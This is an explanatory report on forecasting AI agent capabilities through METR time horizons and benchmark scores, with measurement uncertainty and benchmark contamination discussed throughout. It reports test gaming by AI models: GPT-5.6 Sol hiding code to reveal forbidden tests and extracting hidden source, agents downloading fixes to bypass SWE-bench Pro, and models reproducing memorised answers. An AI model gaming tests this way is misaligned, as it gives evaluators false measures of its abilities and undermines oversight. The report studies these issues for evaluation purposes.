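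The table gives the same calculation for the other two.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Expected horizon of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 160 minutes |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 250 minutes |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 500 minutes |

METR measured a time horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The long-run trend gave half the measured value, just below the interval, while the other two results lie inside it. The rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to 320 minutes corresponds to a doubling time of 113 days. Even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was exactly 60 minutes, Opus 4.5's interval allows doubling times from 76 to 182 days.

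Forecasters in early 2025 could not have used the two shorter doubling times, because METR fitted them in January 2026 to data that already included 2025 models such as Opus 4.5. Only the long-run trend was available at the time, and it predicted slower progress than occurred.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the 2026 update, METR's original report had noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024. Starting from 60 minutes, those doubling times would have predicted a time horizon of roughly 210 to 480 minutes for Opus 4.5, a range that includes the measured value. But the faster estimate was based on only six data points, so a cautious forecaster had good reason to prefer the trend since 2019.

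Some expectations for 2025 were much higher. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in August that there had been fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that can be checked automatically. With much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs, the horizon might have reached eight hours by then. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in late February, this would have required three doublings in less than six months, or one every 59 days. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of little more than two hours on TH1. Progress was faster than the long-run trend but slower than the boldest forecasts.

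ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the whole period, which suggests a steady acceleration. The later tasks give a different picture. In a test of TH1.1 on the new software, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of 57. That is a doubling every 80 days or so, faster than the 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

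The scale itself may be part of the reason. In 2024, models' time horizons were rising through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The data support the claim that horizons have grown faster since about 2024 than before, but they include too few models from each year to show in which year growth was fastest.

### Running out of long tasks

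Claude Opus 4.6 is a fairer test of the three doubling times because METR published them before it measured this model. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend therefore implies a horizon of about 6.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and the two shorter doubling times imply 7.5 and 9. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the measured value as about 12 hours, higher than all three, but the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result can't rule out any of them.

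Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because long tasks are scarce, the time humans need for them is often estimated, and the test is nearly saturated.

A long horizon estimate can depend on just a few tasks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that all 31 of the long tasks in TH1.1 take exactly eight hours and that the slope $\beta$ is 1. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours should succeed on 60% of them, or about 19, and one with a horizon of 24 hours on 75%, or about 23. Four or five more successes would therefore double the estimated horizon. If some of the tasks are broken, or belong to the same family, the number of successes could easily shift by that much.

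METR kept adding models through the spring of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. On May 8, it added an early measurement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. TH1.1 had been out for little more than three months. A task set that takes a long time to build can become too easy within a few doublings, each of which now takes only a few months.

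Cheating made the problem worse. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and METR (2026) started the usual measurement but found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

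When an agent passes a test without doing the work, a reviewer has to decide whether to count the run as a success or a failure, or exclude it. Because there are so few long tasks, that decision can change the estimated time horizon a great deal. It also affects what the horizon means, because an employer doesn't benefit from such a run.

### The update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR released results on a new task set, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take humans far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work.

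On tasks with checkable results, growth remained exponential. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The original plot, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of seven months. News reports that compare it with Faisal's figure give four months instead, which is close to the trend since 2023 on TH1.1.

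A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth each year. This is close to the 113-day doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, though the two figures come from different tasks, so the match may be partly luck. There is no sign of the slowdown that Ord expected once reinforcement learning became expensive, and no clear sign of further acceleration since 2025.

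The long-run trend was again too slow. At the start of 2026, Cotra calculated that it implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but the models had reached a working week, about 40 hours, by November. In both years, the best model's horizon was therefore about twice as long as the trend since 2019 implied. A forecast based on that trend would have been about six and a half months behind, which is the time the trend takes to double.

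For longer forecasts, errors in the doubling time matter more than errors in METR's estimates of human time. A horizon of one month of work is about two doublings from 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best models would reach it around the middle of 2027, a year before the earliest date in METR's original range. If METR's estimates of human time are too high by a factor of two, they would need one more doubling and reach it in the autumn of 2027. If the estimates are right but each doubling takes 196 days, the long-run average, they would reach it at about the end of 2027. For a horizon of a year, the gap between the dates given by the two doubling times would be much larger.

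Such an error in the human times is quite possible. According to Faisal, METR acknowledges that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Few people will spend weeks on a test task, and a company that wants to measure one properly has to pay several people to do it. For long tasks, the horizon increasingly depends on experts' guesses about how long people would take.

METR also tested work that no program can score. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

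The models have improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR would have rated every model "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". METR still couldn't use any of the designs, so a design can apparently approach the required standard without being something a researcher would want to run.

A plausible reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to follow, because the outcome may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether it was a success. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said that fully understanding these abilities would take much more work.

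It is hard to predict how fast models are closing this gap. METR has only a few tests of judgment, and its researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such work is especially hard to quantify. Ratings such as "borderline above the bar" have no doubling time, unlike a horizon measured in hours. Forecasters therefore can't use METR's trend to predict when agents will be good at deciding which evaluation to build, even if agents can soon do a month of programming on it.

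## How reliable the time-horizon trend is

Even for programming tasks with checkable results, METR's trend depends on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take humans, a sample of a few hundred tasks, and an assumption about the shape of growth. Some errors would multiply every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged, but errors that mostly affect the newest models would change the growth rate, which is worse for a long forecast.

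### What a measurement error does to a forecast

Suppose that every measured horizon is $k$ times too long. Models will then reach any given true horizon later than the trend implies, by

$$\Delta = D \log_2 k$$

where $D$ is the doubling time.

| Horizons too long by a factor of | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2.3 | 8 months | 4 months |
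| 10 | 23 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 47 months | 24 months |

When METR announced the trend in 2025, it argued that even a tenfold error would shift the arrival date of an ability by only about two years. Horizons now double faster, so the same error would shift the date by about one year.

An error in the doubling time can shift the forecast more than an error in the horizon's level. Going from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 to a year of work, about 2,000 hours, takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in the summer of 2028. At the long-run average of 196 days, they would get there at the end of 2029. That 16-month gap is longer than the delay from a tenfold error in level at the faster rate.

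### How long the tasks take people

The human times are least certain for the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In TH1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Across the whole set, 29% of task lengths come from an expert's judgment, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

METR estimated the errors in its task lengths by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing early estimates with times it measured later. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily take two hours or 30. Under METR's noise model, averaging four attempts reduces the factor to about 1.6.

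These errors probably make the strongest models' horizons too long, because the tasks with the highest ratings are disproportionately those whose ratings are too high. To estimate by how much, METR added artificial noise to the times, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to data without noise. This suggested that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours should be 25% to 40% lower, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In a cruder check, METR capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

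The noise had little effect on estimates for models before Opus 4.5, so it makes recent growth look faster than it was. Using one of METR's adjusted values for Opus 4.6 (7 hours and 38 minutes) raises the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet from just under 100 days to about 120. A single model has much less effect on a trend fitted to many models over several years.

The blogger ErnestScribbler confirmed this in a reanalysis published on November 29, 2026. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, whether it comes from several successful attempts, a single attempt or an estimate. ErnestScribbler dropped that assumption, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

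The horizons themselves were less robust. If METR's participants were all faster or slower than typical engineers by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after six hours shows that a task can take longer than the successful attempts suggest. METR's noise adjustment has the opposite effect, so the true horizons could be longer or shorter than the published ones.

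More skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, the times recorded for those tasks are too short relative to the easy ones, which compresses the upper end of the scale and might change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the data to do so.

The measured growth rate depends partly on whether the people timed on long tasks were as skilled as those timed on short ones. On TH1.1, the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. If the people timed on five-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on short ones, the true rise would be roughly 7.5 doublings, or one every 131 days. If weaker people did the long tasks, true growth would be slower than METR reports.

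Estimates of how long tasks take humans can distort the trend. When METR calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, growth was again exponential but with a shorter doubling time, which METR attributed to that benchmark's time estimates.

Direct comparisons between humans and AI are even more sensitive to who took part. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead bases the horizon on the task length at which the success curves of humans and AI cross. Opus 4.5's horizon is then only 35.9 minutes if engineers with better incentives would do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. But that assumption moves the estimated date at which AI reaches human level only from early to late 2026.

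### Which tasks are in the set

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. TH1.1 has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. A different selection could often halve or double a model's measured horizon.

A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about seven. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench problems, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Such a jump could mean that the model had seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The RE-Bench problems focus on optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 seems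 particularly good, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how sensitive a horizon is to a few tasks.

The measured trend also depends on which tasks are selected. When METR switched from TH1 to TH1.1, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although part of the change may be because METR measured fewer models on the new tasks. Extrapolated from Opus 4.5, the two rates give dates for a one-month horizon that are about five and a half months apart.

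The new value is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR admits this is a lenient test. The interval shows how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the old and new task sets largely overlap. METR considers the new set enough of an improvement to justify slightly changing what it measures. But it chose the tasks without a strict rule, so another revision could change the trend again.

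Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated the task set, and the interval for its time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 13 months of progress, so the measurement alone could not show whether the model was on trend or a year ahead of it.

The curve METR fits to each model's results also matters more near the end of the scale. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only added successes. This happened because failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double their 80% horizons. METR warns that, for similar reasons, improving on hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon.

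The growth trend depends much less on the choice of success curve. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, one commenter points out that many different curves produce the same exponential growth in horizons. Nguyen and Fithian, whose more flexible curve predicts agents' results better than METR's, don't dispute the exponential growth either.

### Has growth passed its steepest point?

A bigger dispute is about the shape of the trend over time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models on TH1, the last of them released in November 2025:

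$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the steepness and timing of the rise. In this fit, growth was steepest on June 6, 2025, and had been slowing since. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its steepest point was far in the future.

The S-curve fits the horizons much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, but Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing a horizon of 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, but missing GPT-2's two seconds by a factor of ten adds less than 0.1. The S-curve therefore fits the latest few models closely and the early ones have almost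 no effect on it, whereas METR's line gives every doubling equal weight.

Later measurements have ruled out this curve. An S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and this one is steepest in June 2025. o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after that date, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on TH1, which implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, reached 289 minutes on the same tasks, though its uncertainty interval included the ceiling. By November 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take people a working week, more than ten times the ceiling. That result comes from new tasks, but changes to the task set have never moved a horizon by close to that factor.

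Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies the abilities of the base language model by the benefit of reasoning, with each following an S-curve. Base abilities grew fastest in November 2024, and the benefit of reasoning was projected to grow fastest in June 2026. They prove that the product of several such curves, spaced evenly in time, grows exponentially until the last one levels off. On this view, a long exponential trend consists of a series of breakthroughs and ends when they stop.

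This model matches METR's long-run trend until about July 2026 and then predicts a plateau. Instead, by November the longest horizon was about twice what the long-run trend implied. The model could still be right if its prediction assumed no new breakthrough and the sharp improvement in pretraining since February 2026 was one. But then forecasters couldn't use it to tell when growth will stop unless they could predict breakthroughs.

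The arithmetic supports METR's objection that the early part of an S-curve can't be used to determine its ceiling. When an exponential trend reaches five hours, an S-curve that started out identical has reached 4.8 hours if its ceiling is 100 hours, or 4.98 hours if its ceiling is 1,000 hours. No measurement of time horizons is precise enough to distinguish between these two S-curves.

The same arithmetic means the data can't rule out a ceiling somewhat above current horizons. In the updated version of *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four reasonable curves to TH1.1 almost equally well, but the curves' forecasts differed widely. METR's claim that growth hasn't slowed is right so far, but it is a weak basis for predicting several more years of growth. Ge and colleagues claim little more than this, since they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

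### Messier work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Each one is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and cites five systematic differences from real work that METR had listed itself, including automatic scoring.

METR rated its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. Agents did much worse on the less structured tasks. In follow-up work, agents' performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

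Forecasts depend on whether the gap between tidy and messy work stays constant. METR found similar but noisier growth in subsets of its original tasks, which suggests that messiness shortens horizons without slowing their growth much. Agents would then reach a given horizon on messy work a fixed time after reaching it on tidy work. However, this evidence comes from models released by early 2025, and METR scored even its messier tasks automatically.

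More recent comparisons suggest that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large. At 80% success, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts benchmark-based horizons at 33 and 41 times those that OpenAI and Google report for their own work. If the gap is constant and benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons on real work lag by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean that horizons on real work double more slowly.

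### Other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing benchmarks to extend the method to other kinds of work. Where results for individual tasks or difficulty levels were available, METR fitted a curve for each model as usual. Most benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve, so for those METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks and calculated only the horizon.

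METR also excluded from the main analysis any benchmark on which task length hardly predicts failure, meaning that for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's own tasks, the average multiplier is about 1.8. The exclusion is sensible because a time horizon means little if long tasks are no harder than short ones, but it limits the results to fields where longer tasks are clearly harder.

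Growth was similar in the remaining fields, but the horizons differed widely. If the horizon in one field is 100 times shorter than in programming and doubles every 3.6 months, agents in that field would reach today's programming horizon in two years.

According to Transformer's critique, these results don't make the trend more credible. Annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are as unrealistic as METR's, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of these benchmarks. If every benchmark has the same flaws, their agreement is weak evidence. The objection is strongest for jobs that none of the benchmarks resemble, since training that raises scores in programming or mathematics may also make models more useful in those fields.

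The recent acceleration may not extend to other fields even if exponential growth does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, but there was too little early data to detect one reliably. In the field where horizons are 100 times shorter, a 100-fold increase would take about three and a half years at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, instead of two years at the recent faster pace.

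## Forecasts built from benchmark scores

A forecaster who distrusts METR's estimates of human time can use benchmark scores directly, since a success rate doesn't depend on how long a task takes people. One such forecast, published in February 2025, gave figures for January 2026, so readers can check its accuracy.

### Predicting agents from ordinary tests

Fitting an ordinary scaling law requires training the same kind of model at several sizes, which few researchers can afford. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used the scores of 77 existing models on eight standard tests of skills such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others. A single weighted average of the scores, called the first principal component or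 PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three such averages accounted for about 97%.

The method then has two parts:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(Y_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

Here $S_m$ is the short list of capability scores for model $m$, and $C_m$ is its training compute. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently its model family turns compute into capability. $Y_m$ is the model's success rate on a harder task, and $\sigma^{-1}$ converts that rate into log-odds, so the success rate follows an S-curve as capability grows. The second equation is the same for all families, so researchers can fit it to models from many companies, including those that don't publish their training compute.

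Ruan and colleagues tried this on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They left out the best 10% of models, fitted the equation to the rest, and accurately predicted the missing scores. Programming ability had a large weight in both fits. But the best 10% included only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The method also needs a model's scores on ordinary tests, so the model has to exist already. Forecasting next year's agents therefore requires first predicting how capable next year's models will be.

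### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues added that step. They compared six methods, which start from either a model's release date or its pretraining compute. Two methods predict the benchmark score directly with an S-curve. The other four first use a straight line to predict general ability, measured by PC-1 or by an Elo rating, and then use an S-curve to convert that into a score. The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. As in chess, a model gains more points for beating a strong opponent.

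They tested the six methods on past results from 38 models and six benchmarks. Partly because of these tests and partly because the data were easy to get, they chose the route from release date to Elo rating to benchmark score:

$$\text{Elo}(d) = a + b\,d, \qquad \text{score}(d) = \sigma\big(k\,(\text{Elo}(d) - m)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $m$ is the rating at which an agent succeeds half the time, and $k$ sets the steepness. Together the two steps give an S-curve over time, as the direct method does. Many models have an Elo rating, but the researchers had run only 17 on SWE-bench Verified with their own simple scaffold. The two-step method makes this small sample less of a problem because it estimates the growth of general ability separately, from the Elo ratings.

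They made one forecast for this simple scaffold (low elicitation) and another for the best publicly reported agents (high elicitation). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best agents | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
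| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best agents was 6 percentage points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The best agent's odds of success were about two thirds of the forecast odds on SWE-bench Verified and 2.3 times the forecast odds on Cybench.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports the SWE-bench score as Claude Opus 4.5's average over five trials, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 77.9% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%. Human forecasters surveyed made a similar mistake, with a median forecast of 88%.

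Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which an agent must break into a system and find hidden text. Anthropic ran 39 of them, and Opus 4.5 solved 82% on a single attempt, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier. If the forecast of 66% had been for the start of November, it would have looked slightly too high for Anthropic's models, so a single release can change whether a forecast for a fixed date looks too high or too low.

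A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13, but on only five of the seven problems. If it had scored 0 on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, still above the forecast of 0.73. But that forecast assumed little elicitation, so better prompts and tools may explain some of the difference.

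Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when the best agents would reach high scores, although for RE-Bench they again assumed low elicitation.

| Score | Predicted date | 95% interval | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | Between late February and September 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Between February and April 2026 |
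| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | Probably by the end of 2025 |

The Cybench date is approximate because the reports differ. *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's results on 35 of the tasks, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect score on single attempts in February. AI World describes that result as success within 30 attempts and credits Claude Mythos Preview with the first perfect score on single attempts. In both accounts, agents passed 90% at least eight months before the predicted date. The RE-Bench interval spans almost eight years, so the actual date was likely to fall within it.

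### Why some forecasts were too low

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they left out recent advances in inference scaling, and some of them thought their estimates were too conservative. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved through pretraining. The estimates did prove too conservative for Cybench and RE-Bench, but longer reasoning during the test was probably not the only reason. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified without extended thinking and 80.6% with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens. At least on this benchmark, the gains of 2025 must have come largely from training.

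Training on agent tasks can also change the relationship between a model's Elo rating and its agent benchmark score, which the forecast assumes is fixed. Elo ratings reflect which answers people prefer in a chat, and a company can train a model to fix software or find security flaws without making its chat answers much more popular. If companies did more of this kind of training in 2025, agents would have improved faster than their Elo ratings suggested.

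### Why SWE-bench Verified fell short

The 87% forecast would have required a single agent to solve as many SWE-bench Verified problems as all the models in Epoch AI's own runs combined. Across those runs, 87% is the share of problems that at least one model had solved.

Flawed problems may explain part of the shortfall, but estimates of their number differ. Epoch AI puts the error rate at 5% to 10% and doubts that flawed problems kept scores near 80%. OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every other problem would score about 84%, just above the actual result.

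OpenAI found that 35.5% of the problems it audited had tests that required one specific implementation, and 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never gives. An agent therefore fails if it fixes the bug correctly but gives its function a different name.

An agent that has seen the original fix can pass anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled when the software's developers had added the option that the tests required. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the six months before OpenAI published its findings in February 2026. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem in the set. Each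 of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

Filtering doesn't fully keep test questions and solutions out of training data. Anthropic removes documents that share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test, but reworded versions still get through. On one competition problem, Opus 4.5's working ended with 27,903 + 32,768, which equals 60,671, but the model gave the official answer, 237, which suggests it had seen that answer in training.

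Flawed tests lower benchmark scores, and leaked answers raise them. A forecast can come close to the actual score because these two errors happen to cancel, and a score 6 points below the forecast doesn't show that agents were less capable than expected.

### The move to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. It has 1,865 problems, including 731 public ones that cover four programming languages instead of one. Opus 4.5 scored 52.0% on it, 29 percentage points lower than on the older test. OpenAI found some leaked material in the new test too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

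Scores on the new test, SWE-Bench Pro, still depend on the scaffold. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tested every model with the same simple scaffold, which had only a command line.

| Model | Developer's own figure | Same simple scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% |

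GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by about 4 points in the developers' figures but trails it by about 6 when both models use the same scaffold, so anyone who forecasts a score on this benchmark has to specify how the agent will run.

The results also suggest that the 54% forecast for a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified was much too low. The forecast was based on the assumption that simple scaffolds would remain 33 points behind the best ones. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 lost almost nothing with a simple scaffold, so it would probably have scored far above 54% on the older test. Not every model does this well with a simple scaffold. GPT-5 scored about 25 points lower with the command line than with OpenAI's own scaffold.

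Agents also found new shortcuts. With unrestricted access to the command line, some looked up the fix in the project's version history or downloaded the corrected code. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but expects stronger models may find other ways around the test.

### Forecasts near the ceiling

Even a test without flaws or leaks becomes less informative as scores approach 100%, because equal gains in capability add fewer and fewer points there on an S-curve. The table assumes a curve with a steepness of 1.

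| Capability above the 50% level | Score | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |

Under this curve, going from 97% to 98% takes as much progress as going from 50% to 60%. On SWE-bench Verified, the step from 97% to 98% is only five problems, far fewer than the benchmark's flawed problems. A forecast of 90% to 100% for late 2026 would have been correct, but almost any forecaster who expected further progress could have made it. It would also have fitted either an agent that had barely passed 90% or a far more capable one.

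Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Forecasting further ahead therefore requires a scale that can still measure progress after individual benchmarks saturate.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides such a scale. Ho and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

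where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

A made-up example with a steepness of 1 shows how the method connects different benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. Its capability is then two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are four units apart. If model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, it is two units more capable than A, and the formula predicts that it would score 98% on the easy one.

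The original study did this for 1,324 scores at once, using the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that gave the smallest squared errors. An old benchmark, WinoGrande, served as the zero point. The public index now uses 41 benchmarks and includes only models with results on at least four, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These values are arbitrary, but a gain of 10 points should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

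A single number can't capture every difference between models. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, which suggests that Anthropic trains its models more heavily for programming. Leaked answers and other flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. Epoch AI runs many of the tests itself and uses independent leaderboards to limit selective reporting by developers.

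Ho and colleagues tested their scale as a forecasting tool. A straight line through the best models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model, so this is the same kind of error that made the Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts too low.

### Testing for an acceleration

The acceleration that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024 was weak evidence by itself. When they applied their method to artificial data with steady growth, they still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's study of April 2026 was a stricter test. It found a speedup on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on WeirdML V2.

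The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so they judged the curves by how well they predicted later models' results. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones, then repeated the process, adding one model at a time. The main comparison used the average error on models released in the six months after the last one in the fit.

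On the three measures where progress sped up, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study provides strong evidence that progress accelerated but doesn't establish a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

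The three measures are not fully independent, since the ECI and the mathematics index share some mathematics benchmarks. The change also can't be traced to one cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute within the same few months.

The winning curve also relies on hindsight, because it separates reasoning models from the others, which a forecaster could not have done before the first reasoning models appeared. When Pimpale and colleagues published their forecast in February 2025, there were too few reasoning models to estimate a separate trend with any confidence.

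## How the agent products of 2025 performed

The models behind the 2025 benchmark scores also reached customers that year in products that browse websites, operate software or write code. OpenAI released Operator, which uses websites on a customer's behalf, 17 days after Altman wrote that agents might join the workforce. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread among software developers. When a large test of freelance work came out in the autumn, Manus, a general-purpose agent, had the best score.

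### Operator

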